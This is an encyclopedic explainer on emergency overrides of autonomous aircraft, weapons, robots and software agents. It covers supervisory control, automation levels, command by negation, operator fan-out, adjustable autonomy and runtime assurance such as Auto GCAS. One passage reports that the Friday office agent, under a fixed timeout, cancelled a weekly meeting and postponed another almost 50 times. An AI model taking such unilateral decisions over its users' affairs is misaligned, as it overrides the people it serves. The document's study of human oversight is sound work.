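# Emergency override of autonomous military and robotic systems

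## What does it mean to override a machine only in emergencies?

An emergency override is an intervention that stops an autonomous machine, or takes control away from it, because serious harm is imminent. Engineers build such overrides into aircraft, driverless cars, industrial robots and weapons. The subordinate machine, called the unit, has local control as long as it chooses and carries out its actions without asking permission. The supervisor is a person or automatic monitor that watches the unit and may override it, which means stopping or replacing what it is doing. A design has emergency-only override if the supervisor may intervene only when a stated danger is imminent.

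Such systems can differ widely. Some fighter jets carry a computer (the US Air Force's version is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS) that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In that case, the machine is the supervisor and overrides a human pilot.

An air-defence battery such as the American Patriot is a unit that can run in an automatic mode, in which it picks out incoming threats and fires at them unless its supervisor, the crew, steps in.

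A driverless taxi carries passengers through a city and makes nearly all the driving decisions itself. Staff stand by to help from a remote office, which may be many miles from the car when something goes wrong.

### Supervisory control

The idea behind these arrangements came from research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control these vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. In the simplest case, the operator steers every movement. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank saw no prospect at the time of a fully autonomous machine for such a demanding environment. They proposed supervisory control instead, in which a person sets goals for one or more machines, assigns them tasks, monitors them and occasionally steps in.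 A computer in each machine reads the sensors and drives the motors by itself.

A mechanical arm under development at MIT in the late 1970s shows the division of labour. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded a short program that told the arm to grip the nut, turn it half a circle and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back and turned it again. The operator didn't have to intervene unless something went wrong, and could then pull on the control stick to take manual control or press a stop button to freeze the arm until giving it further orders.

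### From consent to exception

Supervisory control does not specify how often a person must step in. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA study, describes a range from direct manual control, where the pilot flies the aircraft, to autonomous operation, where the automation needs no attention from the pilot. The stages in between include steering with the computer's help and giving orders to an autopilot. Two others, management by consent and management by exception, bear directly on overrides. In management by consent, the automation works towards a goal on its own but waits for approval before each new phase or critical step. The Airbus A320, for example, would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it, and Billings knew of no earlier case of this in aircraft automation. In management by exception, the automation does everything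 the flight requires unless the pilot objects. The flight management computers of 1991 could already conduct an entire flight that way.

Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace management by exception to writers on industrial management in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that a manager should receive only condensed reports, in which an assistant had already pointed out any departures from past averages. In the 1970s, control engineers used a computer to do the assistant's job.

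Emergency-only override is a narrower form of management by exception. Billings's pilots could object for any reason, and fairly often did, for instance because air traffic control had changed the route. Under emergency-only override, a change of plan is not enough, and the supervisor must point to a danger identified in advance. Otherwise the unit's decision stands, even if the supervisor would have chosen differently.

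Many professionals want more say than an emergency-only override gives them. In *Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it gave them control. Some 78% said that automation had surprised them at least once. They leaned more towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. On that evidence, an emergency is a mixed case, because time is short but the task is highly critical. Billings worried that pilots would come to give consent without thinking.

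Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is a departure from the expected in the process itself, from an exception, which is a judgement about how well the responsible party is coping. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, but if both crews have noticed and are already turning away, there is no exception and the controller has no reason to intervene. The same distinction applies to emergency overrides. An override triggered by danger alone will interrupt units that are already dealing with the danger. To avoid that, the supervisor needs some estimate of what the unit is about to do, which is much harder to get than evidence of danger.

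### The ten-level scale

Sheridan and Verplank's report also contained a table of ten levels of automation, which researchers still cite. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Four of the levels matter most for overrides:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves | Withhold approval |
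| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Object before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Try to halt or repair what has already begun |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing, as far as this action goes |

Level 5 is management by consent, and level 6 is management by exception with a deadline. At level 7, the person learns of the action only afterwards, so an override can only address its consequences.

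Most people know the scale only in a shortened form, and Johnson and colleagues went back to the three-page original to see what had been left out. At level 6 of the original, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The shortened version allows "a restricted time to veto", which may not be enough for someone supervising a missile battery. The original table also listed no stop function for the human, although level 6 makes little sense without one. Its title limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", so a level describes one decision rather than a whole vehicle. A driverless car might brake for a pedestrian at level 7 but wait for approval, at level 5, before crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels.

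The scale has no level for emergency-only override. It covers who acts and when the person is told, but not which reasons entitle the person to interfere. Dekker and Woods make the related complaint that neither the scale nor most of the literature around it explains how a supervisor should decide when to step in and when to back off.

### In, on and out of the loop

A looser vocabulary sorts systems by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. The loop was originally a literal circuit. *Humanwashing* (2026) revisits a diagram by Sheridan and colleagues that adds a person to a circuit of sensors and actuators that is already complete without one. The person receives information from the sensors and sends instructions to the actuators.

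*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) offers stricter definitions. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override them. For the remaining label, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe a machine that runs within preset safety limits without routine human intervention. Their example is balancing loads on an electricity grid within milliseconds, which no person could do. On these definitions, consent puts the supervisor in the loop, while exception and emergency-only override put the supervisor on the loop.

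None of the three labels specifies how much time or knowledge the person has. A technician with a day to question a maintenance forecast and a crew member with a few seconds to stop a missile launch are both on the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* rightly argues that someone who watches and deliberately holds back still contributes, because they would have intervened if the decision had been bad, but this is true only if they would have noticed the fault and reacted soon enough. If the machine acts in less time than a person needs to understand the screen, the person is nominally on the loop but cannot intervene in time.

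Having a person in the loop does not guarantee oversight either. Approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight, according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). An American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons similarly argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises little or no judgement (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, 2020).

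*Humanwashing* distinguishes a control loop, through which a person can instruct the machine, from an information loop, through which the person only learns what is happening. A supervisor may have the authority to stop a machine and a working stop button, but not know that it is time to press it. Psychologists call one version of this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), operators who go from doing a job to watching it lose their grasp of the situation, yet must still be alert enough to intervene at the moments that matter. "Out of the loop" can therefore describe either a system that never involved a person or a person who has lost track.

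### Four acts that share one name

"Override" can mean a veto, an abort, a takeover or a shutdown, and a system that permits one may not permit the others.

A veto comes before the action. For example, a battery signals that it will fire at a certain track, and the operator forbids it. The battery keeps local control of everything else, and the operator needs to know only that this one shot is wrong.

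An abort stops an action already under way, as when a crew destroys its own missile in flight or a worker halts a robot arm in mid-swing. Ordering an abort is riskier than ordering a veto, because stopping partway can be worse than finishing. For example, an airliner that abandons its take-off too late may run off the end of the runway.

In a full takeover, the supervisor makes the decisions in the unit's place. This is the hardest kind of override for the supervisor, who needs the skill to do the unit's job, a working connection, and an accurate picture of what the machine is doing at that moment. Even with the MIT arm, by the time the operator grabbed the control stick, its position no longer matched the arm's, and the system had to remove the mismatch before work could continue.

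A shutdown takes control from the unit without giving it to anyone else. That works for a factory robot, which usually does no harm standing still, but it would be fatal in a jet at low altitude.

A buyer or regulator therefore learns very little from the statement that "a human can override the system" until somebody specifies which act is available and how late it still works. Sharma and Pursiainen's on-the-loop supervisor can "monitor, interrupt, override, or reclaim control", which combines several of the four acts. They also point to ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification that treats the transfer of control as a separate topic, alongside whether people can observe the machine's state.

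### Who supervises whom

A machine can also fit the definition of a supervisor. Billings described several aircraft in which the automation restrained the pilot. The A320's flight control computers held bank, pitch and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) within fixed limits. Pilots could exceed those limits only by switching off parts of the system or by flying below the values at which it cut out. The American F-16 fighter also had hard limits. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner had similar protection, but the pilot could overrule the computer by deliberately applying extra force to the controls, so the aircraft had two layers of supervision.

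The order can also be reversed, with a person overseeing an automatic monitor that oversees the machine. A driverless car can brake for an obstacle long before anyone in a remote office could react, while the staff deal with problems that unfold over minutes. For power grids and other infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend a similar mixture that leaves time-critical stabilisation to automatic control and requires human approval for steps whose failure would do major damage.

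When two layers disagree, somebody has to decide which one prevails. Supporters of hard limits argue that they keep an aircraft controllable up to the edge of what it can do, whatever the pilot demands. Opponents argue that a pilot may, very rarely, need the aircraft's full capability to avoid a collision or survive a serious failure, and may be willing to risk damaging it. Soviet designers of the MiG-29 and Su-27 fighters chose softer limits, which let the pilot go further, though the aircraft became progressively harder to fly. Billings did not expect a simple answer. He observed that hard limits put the designer, rather than the pilot, in ultimate command, and that such emergencies were so rare that either side would struggle to find evidence for its view.

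## How much should the unit decide for itself?

An emergency override supplements an earlier choice about how many decisions to leave to the unit. The first reason to leave it many is poor communication. Signals take time to reach a distant machine, and contact may be intermittent because of physics (as in space) or because operators limit transmissions for security. The operator may also be away or busy. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, treat all of these as forms of neglect and argue that a machine needs autonomy to compensate for them.

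Even a reliable link has limited bandwidth, and a unit's sensors often pick up more about its surroundings than it can send. Schaub (2017), in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*, points out that when a decision is referred upwards, somebody has to transmit the facts and somebody else has to understand them before anyone can decide. In missile defence this takes too long. According to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, a headquarters ashore can alert a ship to a ballistic missile, but the delay on the link prevents the headquarters from directing the shot accurately. A person who must approve everything can also look after only a few machines.

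A unit has information about only its own part of the situation. A drone that takes the shortest route to its target may cross another drone's path. Since about the 1980s, naval headquarters have been able to combine more sources of intelligence than a ship can handle. A distant supervisor may therefore have better information than the unit about the operation as a whole, but worse information about what will happen in the next few seconds.

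Identical units also share their mistakes. If one drone's software mistakes a farm vehicle for a missile launcher, every drone running that software is likely to do the same, whereas ten human crews probably wouldn't all make the same error. These mistakes are also harder to correct. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) point out in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that in unfamiliar conditions a supervisor may not understand the situation well enough to judge whether the automation is working properly. Tessier and Dehais add that algorithms cannot cope with situations outside their design, and that some decisions, notably military ones, must be made by a person.

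### Command by negation

Navies faced the same trade-off with human subordinates. Captains once followed fights from the bridge, slept a few metres away, and could make the important decisions themselves because events usually moved slowly. In the Second World War, radar began to supply information that a crew could not combine quickly enough on the bridge, so the US Navy set up a separate room for that work, the Combat Information Centre, and its allies followed. Aircraft and guided weapons then shortened the time for each decision. Captains could not stay available and fully informed around the clock, so they began letting warfare officers make decisions, usually about the use of weapons.

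Australian officers call this arrangement command by veto, though the usual term in allied documents is command by negation. The captain authorises a trained officer to carry out a defined set of pre-planned responses without asking first. The officer announces an intention and may assume approval unless the captain changes or forbids it. This is management by exception among people, and the captain remains accountable.

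Most of the delegated responses are defensive or procedural, because a ship under missile attack has seconds to react, while its own attacks can usually wait. An Australian captain never delegates the launch of a long-range strike weapon such as the Tomahawk cruise missile. On some lesser matters, such as giving an authorised reply when another warship challenges the ship by radio, the officer may act first and report afterwards. How much an officer may do alone also depends on the threat, the readiness of the weapons and whether the captain is in the operations room.

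The captain is normally present, in the room or on a communication circuit, because silence can count as approval only if the captain has heard the proposal and could have objected. Being present also makes it safer for the captain to delegate generously, since the captain can take a decision back at once.

### Mission command and the loss of contact

In mission command, the superior states the purpose and the intended result, and the subordinate chooses the means. The idea goes back to the Prussian army, but captains at sea worked this way for centuries because they had no choice. In the First World War, Lieutenant Henry Stoker, who commanded the Australian submarine AE2, had orders to get through the Dardanelles, sink any minelayers he saw and then "run amok" in the Sea of Marmara to disrupt Turkish shipping to Gallipoli. He had little military intelligence and no modern means of communication,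 so he did his own reconnaissance and weighed the risks himself, and no superior could veto his decisions.

American military writers disagree about whether command by negation is the same as mission command. General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in 2012 that the services' doctrines differed only in phrasing. Schaub, an army officer writing at the Naval War College, thinks the difference is real. In his account, a force under mission command is organised to need less information because its commanders will be badly informed, while command by negation relies on constant network traffic to keep the commander well informed. He also claims that command by negation requires approval for every action by default and so signals distrust. That goes too far, since command by negation is meant to let the officer act without waiting for approval.

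His objection about networks is stronger, and Virgadamo (2019), in *Doctrinal Shortfalls in Navy Mission Command*, states it more precisely. Command by negation assumes that the commander can observe what the subordinate is doing and send a message to stop it. Neither is possible when an enemy jams communications or when the fleet keeps radio silence to avoid detection. Virgadamo concedes that the navy's system could in theory work without communications if the commander had made the intent clear, but he argues that in practice officers rely on the network.

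An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a May 2016 meeting on how to fight with widely dispersed ships, where one participant complained that staffs were issuing rudder and engine orders by chat message. When someone asked who else had experienced such close control, a striking number of people raised their hands. According to the article, doctrine allowed command by negation, but intrusive supervision kept the navy from using it fully.

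Experimental evidence on which arrangement works better is thin. Virgadamo describes a Swedish study in which participants put out simulated fires under directive command, command by negation or a control condition. Command by negation worked better overall, and its performance declined less as the task became more complex. With many subordinate units and heavy time pressure, however, all three did equally badly. None of the three was labelled mission command, so the study is little direct evidence about it. Virgadamo argues more convincingly that a force that loses contact will have to work from intent, whether or not that is the best method. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* predicts that commanders will keep moving between the two arrangements as circumstances change.

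### From officers to machines

Command by negation relies on a tactical understanding that the captain and the officer share. An officer trained in the same navy can often guess what the captain would forbid, and can ask about unusual cases. A machine may have only written limits to go on. On Australia's Hobart-class destroyers, for instance, a person sets in advance the features a threat must have before the Aegis combat system will fire a missile or recommend firing one. In one arrangement the system then fires unless a person intervenes, and in another a person must take a physical step before the missile can leave. In both, somebody makes part of the command decision while programming the system, before the target appears.

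The list of permitted responses, the advance notice and the watching supervisor all carry over to machines fairly well. But an officer can notice when a case falls within the written limits and the captain would still refuse permission, and a machine may lack that ability. An airliner might match the speed and heading set for an attacking aircraft, and a machine that checks only those two features would treat it as an attacker. Such a machine needs narrower limits than an officer would, and its supervisor needs to see more of the reasons for each action.

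Mission command is harder to transfer to machines. Stoker could act on the order "run amok" because he understood what the Gallipoli campaign required. Virgadamo complains that US naval doctrine does not define verbs such as "destroy", "neutralise" and "seize", which leaves even human officers unsure what result the commander wants. The gap between the order and the intended result could be wider for a machine. Software that interpreted such an order would need a great deal of knowledge that the order leaves out, and before contact was lost, the supervisor would need good reasons to trust its interpretation.

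The US Navy has not decided how to command its robotic vessels and aircraft. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy weighs creating robotic autonomous systems commander amid unmanned push* (2026), Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, was considering a dedicated commander for them within each strike group, but said the navy was still in a "discovery phase".

### Four stages of a task

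A single machine can have a lot of autonomy in one part of its work and almost none in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Designers can set each stage anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. They should choose mainly by the effect on the people involved, including their workload, their understanding of the situation, their tendency to become complacent and their loss of skills.

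A simulated drone that Cummings and Mitchell built for an experiment shows how uneven the settings can be. Its mission was to destroy air defences, and its most automated version worked like this:

| Stage | What the automation did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reported the drone's position, course and weapons | Read the reports |
| Analysing | Combined targets, arrival times and firing windows in a timeline | Looked for clashes in the schedule |
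| Deciding | Checked whether the conditions for arming and firing were met | Changed routes and judged whether to allow each shot |
| Acting | Flew the route, then armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds | Vetoed if necessary |

In another version, the computer recommended changes to the schedule, but the operator had to arm and fire by hand. That drone had more autonomy in planning the mission and less in acting.

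The stages also help a designer decide where an override should take effect. If the drone has the wrong position for a target, a veto stops one shot but leaves the error uncorrected, so the drone may line up the same shot again. The supervisor needs a way to correct the information as well as stop the action.

In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) used an extended version of the framework to ask 13 experts from a drone manufacturer which tasks people and automation shared at the time, and how they should share them in future. The framework is less well supported as a theory of behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher Kaber, agreed with him that such models may not describe what operators of complex real systems do. It is safer to use the framework as a checklist for designers than to predict how well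 a crew will cope.

### How many units can one person supervise?

One reason for giving units more autonomy is to let each person supervise more of them. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that name for the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time. The usual formula is:

**units per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a unit can run alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. If a drone can run alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, the formula gives 300 / 30 + 1 = 11 drones per operator. While the first drone runs alone, the operator has time to help ten others for 30 seconds each before the first needs attention again.

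An operator controlling eleven drones has no rest, because 11 × 30 seconds fills the 330-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite research in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. On these figures, an operator can control at most seven drones without exceeding that limit.

The formula also assumes that help begins the moment a drone needs it. In reality a drone may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the bottom of the fraction:

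**units per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

With the same 300 and 30 seconds, the number falls quickly:

| Average wait for help | Units per person |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 11 |
| 20 seconds | 7 |
| 30 seconds | 6 |
| 70 seconds | 4 |

Cummings and Mitchell studied how long people keep drones waiting. Their 12 participants, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones. Each participant used one of four versions of the system, ranging from a plain table of data to the version that fired unless vetoed. Everyone did an easier half-hour session with 7 events that called for a change of plan, and a harder one with 13.

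Drones waited by far the longest when the operator hadn't noticed a problem, averaging about 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when they queued while the operator helped another drone. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits in the formula, the number of drones it predicted one person could control in the harder session fell by 36% for the version that fired unless vetoed, and by up to 67% for the others. Participants who received scheduling advice struggled badly because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

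Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the percentages are rough. The pattern still fits the out-of-the-loop problem, since even people using the version that fired unless vetoed took time to notice some problems.

More recent research suggests that even these estimates can be too high. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator believes it can. If an operator checks a drone every 120 seconds although it could manage 300, the basic formula gives 120 / 30 + 1 = 5 drones rather than 11. Perkins and colleagues tested their model against the two most common older models and found that both older models overestimated how many robots people could handle. Cook and Smallman likewise mention that earlier attempts to have one crew control several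 Predator drones had limited success. All these averages also assume that drones need help at different times, which is not true if a storm affects them all at once.

### Passing a decision back and forth

In adjustable autonomy, the division of labour changes during operation instead of being fixed in advance, as it has been so far. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, developed a method for this after Friday, an office assistant they had built, went wrong. Each member of a research group had a Friday software agent, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. In the first design, Friday learned from past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. If the user did not answer, Friday waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

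The designers then gave Friday a five-minute limit, after which it made the decision itself. This caused new problems. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. The limit was the same regardless of how much harm a wrong decision could do or how much trouble the delays were causing everyone else.

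Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, which is a planned sequence of handovers. They write H for the human and A for the agent, so H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide and the agent decides if no answer comes. A third kind of step, D, buys time, for instance by postponing the meeting once. The agent compares strategies by expected value. For the human followed by the agent at time T, the value is:

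**∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + N(T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]**

P(t) is the probability density for the human answering at time t, and N(T) is the probability that the human has not answered by T. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the loss from waiting. The integral adds up the cases in which the human answers by T, and the last term covers the rest.

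Suppose the human's decision is worth 10, the agent's is worth 6, and the human has a 50% chance of answering, always after exactly one minute. If the delay lowers the value of either decision by 1, asking first is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, which is better than the 6 from acting at once. If the delay lowers the value by 4, asking first is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, so the agent should act immediately. The two options are equal when the delay lowers the value by 2.

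By the same comparison, the agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's judgement over its own. If the harm grows at a steady rate and the human is as likely to answer in one minute as in the next, that moment never arrives, and the agent should leave the decision with the human. A step that gives the human more time to answer is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate. The extra time adds little if the human will almost certainly answer soon, and it is wasted if the human probably won't answer at all.

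In an emergency, the calculation usually favours letting the machine decide, because delay becomes harmful within seconds and a person may not respond. Buying time can shift the decision back to the person. A drone that circles outside the danger area while its operator considers a target is using the equivalent of a D step, but an aircraft about to hit the ground cannot delay. The method also requires someone to measure the harm of a wrong decision and the harm of delay on the same scale, which is much harder for a missile strike than for a meeting. Even in the office, users also wanted firm rules, so Scerri and colleagues let them forbid or require particular actions by Friday, whatever the calculation favoured.

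Handovers in both directions need a rule about who can take control from whom. Tessier and Dehais describe a case in which a person and a machine can each take the same control from the other at any time. They may then keep taking it back indefinitely, which is inefficient and can be dangerous. To prevent this, a designer can guarantee that once one side has taken control, the other cannot take it back until the first releases it.

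## When should an override fire?

Every override needs a trigger, the rule or judgement that determines when it fires. The two possible errors are a nuisance activation, in which the override fires when there is no emergency, and a missed emergency, in which it fires too late or not at all. A more sensitive trigger usually misses fewer emergencies but causes more nuisance activations. Engineers have worked out the timing most precisely for automatic supervisors, because a computer needs an exact rule.

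### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance means monitoring a system in operation and switching to a backup controller when the system is about to cross a safety limit. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered it with the Simplex architecture (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, *Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). Its main controller performs well but is too complicated to verify, often because it relies on machine learning. The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. A monitor switches between them according to a rule.

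Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built such a system for a small delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. It went through the same steps 20 times a second:

1. The main controller proposes a speed and a rate of turn.
2. The monitor predicts where the robot would be shortly afterwards if it carried out that command.
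3. The monitor checks whether a backup controller could bring the robot back to the path from there without straying more than 1 m.
4. If so, the robot carries out the command. If not, the backup controller takes over.

A second rule returns control to the main controller once the robot is close to the path again. The limit for returning control is tighter than the limit for taking it away, which keeps the two controllers from rapidly switching back and forth at the boundary.

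Jäger and colleagues considered two alternatives to a full switch. A safety filter changes each command only as much as safety requires, but near the safety boundary it can turn on and off rapidly, which makes the movement jerky and wears out the motors. Blending combines the commands of both controllers and gives the backup more weight as danger approaches, but the commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the robot may go straight into it.

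### The last recoverable moment

The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of situations from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. In symbols, where x is the system's current state (its position, speed, heading and so on):

**R = {x : if the backup controller takes over at x, the system stays safe from then on}**

A robot 60 cm from its path may be inside R if it is heading back towards the path, and outside R if it is heading away.

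Suppose the system is inside R and the main controller proposes a command. If the predicted next state is also inside R, the monitor can allow the command, because the backup will still be able to rescue the system at the next check. If the predicted state is outside R, the monitor must switch to the backup now, since the next check may be too late. A system that starts inside R therefore stays inside it, and the backup always takes over from a state it can handle. If the prediction is right, switching earlier would add no safety and would interrupt the main controller unnecessarily, so the monitor should switch at the last moment from which the backup can still succeed.

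This rule also helps with a problem Dekker and Woods identified, that a supervisor needs to know whether the unit is already dealing with the danger. When a diving aircraft is still high up, a monitor can't distinguish a pilot who is about to pull up from one who has passed out. At the last recoverable moment the distinction no longer matters, because a pilot who intended to pull up would already be doing so.

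Some designs leave a margin so that the backup controller can act before the system reaches its safety limit. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses two regions, an inner one where the main controller operates and an outer one that the system must never leave. The backup has to take over after the system leaves the inner region and before it reaches the edge of the outer one. A wider gap between the two boundaries gives the backup more time but leaves the main controller less room.

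### Pulling out of a dive

An aircraft in a dive shows how the rule works in numbers. Suppose it is flying at 200 m/s, about 720 km/h, and descending at 30 degrees. The backup controller's only manoeuvre is a 5 g pull, in which the wings produce a force of five times the aircraft's weight. Roughly one of those five g holds the aircraft up, and the other four bend its path into an arc with a radius of:

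**r = v² / ((n − 1) × g) = 200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 m**

Here n is the 5 g of the pull and g is the acceleration due to gravity. By the time the aircraft is level, it has lost this much height:

**h = r × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 1,020 × 0.134 ≈ 137 m**

The calculation assumes flat ground, constant speed, level wings and a pull-up that reaches full strength at once. Under those assumptions, the aircraft can recover only if the pull-up starts at least 137 m above the ground.

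The aircraft descends 200 × sin 30° = 100 m every second, so each second between the trigger and the pull adds 100 m to the height at which the trigger has to fire:

| Delay before the pull begins | Height at which the trigger must fire |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 137 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 187 m |
| 2 seconds | 337 m |
| 5 seconds | 637 m |

Suppose pilots practise ground attacks in dives like this one and normally start to pull up at 400 m. An automatic monitor with a half-second delay never interrupts them. A supervisor who needs five seconds to notice the danger, decide and act must intervene at 637 m on every run, more than two seconds before the pilot would have pulled up. A slower supervisor has to intervene earlier and more often, and most of the extra interventions are unnecessary.

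Height alone is a poor measure of how close the danger is. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the pull-up uses about 510 m of height, and the aircraft descends 173 m every second. In *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a NASA presentation on ground-collision tests, Skoog (2009) measured the margin in time instead. His "available reaction time" is how much longer the recovery could have been delayed before it was too late. This measure can be compared across dive angles and speeds.

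### How Auto GCAS decides

Auto GCAS, the fighter system that pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground, applies this rule with a human pilot as the main controller. NASA, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory spent nearly three decades developing it. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, perhaps because of distraction, disorientation or a blackout during a hard turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

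Skoog describes a computer that continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. The path starts with a short delay, followed by a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.

The computer also reads ground heights from a stored digital map of the area ahead. It groups the points by distance and keeps only the highest in each group, which produces a simple side view of the terrain. It allows for errors in the map and the predicted path.

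The autopilot takes over when the predicted recovery path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft abruptly upright and pulls about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground, as Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. As long as the predicted recovery path clears the terrain, the aircraft is inside the recoverable region and the pilot keeps control.

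The trigger does not depend on why the pilot has failed to act. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system protects distracted, overloaded and unconscious pilots, and the pilot can override it.

Some accounts include a warning before the override. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* describes a system that prompts the pilot and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. A warning is useful only if it leaves time to react. In the dive above, giving the pilot two seconds to react would mean issuing the warning 200 m higher, where more pilots would be about to pull up anyway.

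### The rescue record

In May 2016, a trainee with the call sign Ocho blacked out in an F-16 during a combat exercise over the south-western United States. His instructor, flying a second F-16, called "recover" several times over the radio but had no other way to intervene. By the time Ocho came round, Auto GCAS had begun to roll his aircraft upright. He saw the ground approaching and pulled up as well.

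A radio call is sometimes enough to wake a pilot who has blacked out. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a pilot who blacked out in December 2025 in an F-16V without the ground collision avoidance system. The aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before repeated calls from another pilot woke him, and he landed safely. A pilot who blacks out while flying low has much less height to spare.

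Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in the latest count, reported in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. That count may be out of date, because the same figures appear on a company web page that still describes events in 2019 as plans. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. According to Air Combat Command, the system had saved four pilots by August 2016, when more than 600 F-16s carried the software.

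Each rescue involves a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Ocho was already waking up, and nobody can know whether he would have recovered in time on his own. The counts also leave out nuisance activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they are not a success rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 98% figure is an estimate of the share of these F-16 crashes that Auto GCAS could prevent. Even so, a dozen rescues is strong evidence that a last-moment override can work in service. Israel plans to fit Auto GCAS to its F-16s, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

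### Computing the region in advance or in operation

A monitor needs the boundary of the recoverable region, which engineers can calculate before the system goes into operation, often as a simple shape such as an ellipsoid. The monitor then only has to do a quick check of whether the current state lies inside. But a single region has to be safe in every condition the system might meet, so it is often too strict. For example, a robot with a region calculated for the sharpest possible bend has to observe the same limits on a straight path, where the override fires earlier than it needs to.

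Alternatively, the monitor can calculate during operation what might happen from the present state, ignoring conditions that don't apply. This gives the main controller more freedom but takes much more computing, and a small onboard computer may not finish the calculation before the next command is due. The method can also be too cautious. To save time, the computer encloses all the possible future positions in simple shapes. The extra space in those shapes can accumulate from step to step until the monitor predicts a danger that isn't there. Auto GCAS keeps the calculation manageable by predicting one standard recovery instead of every possible one.

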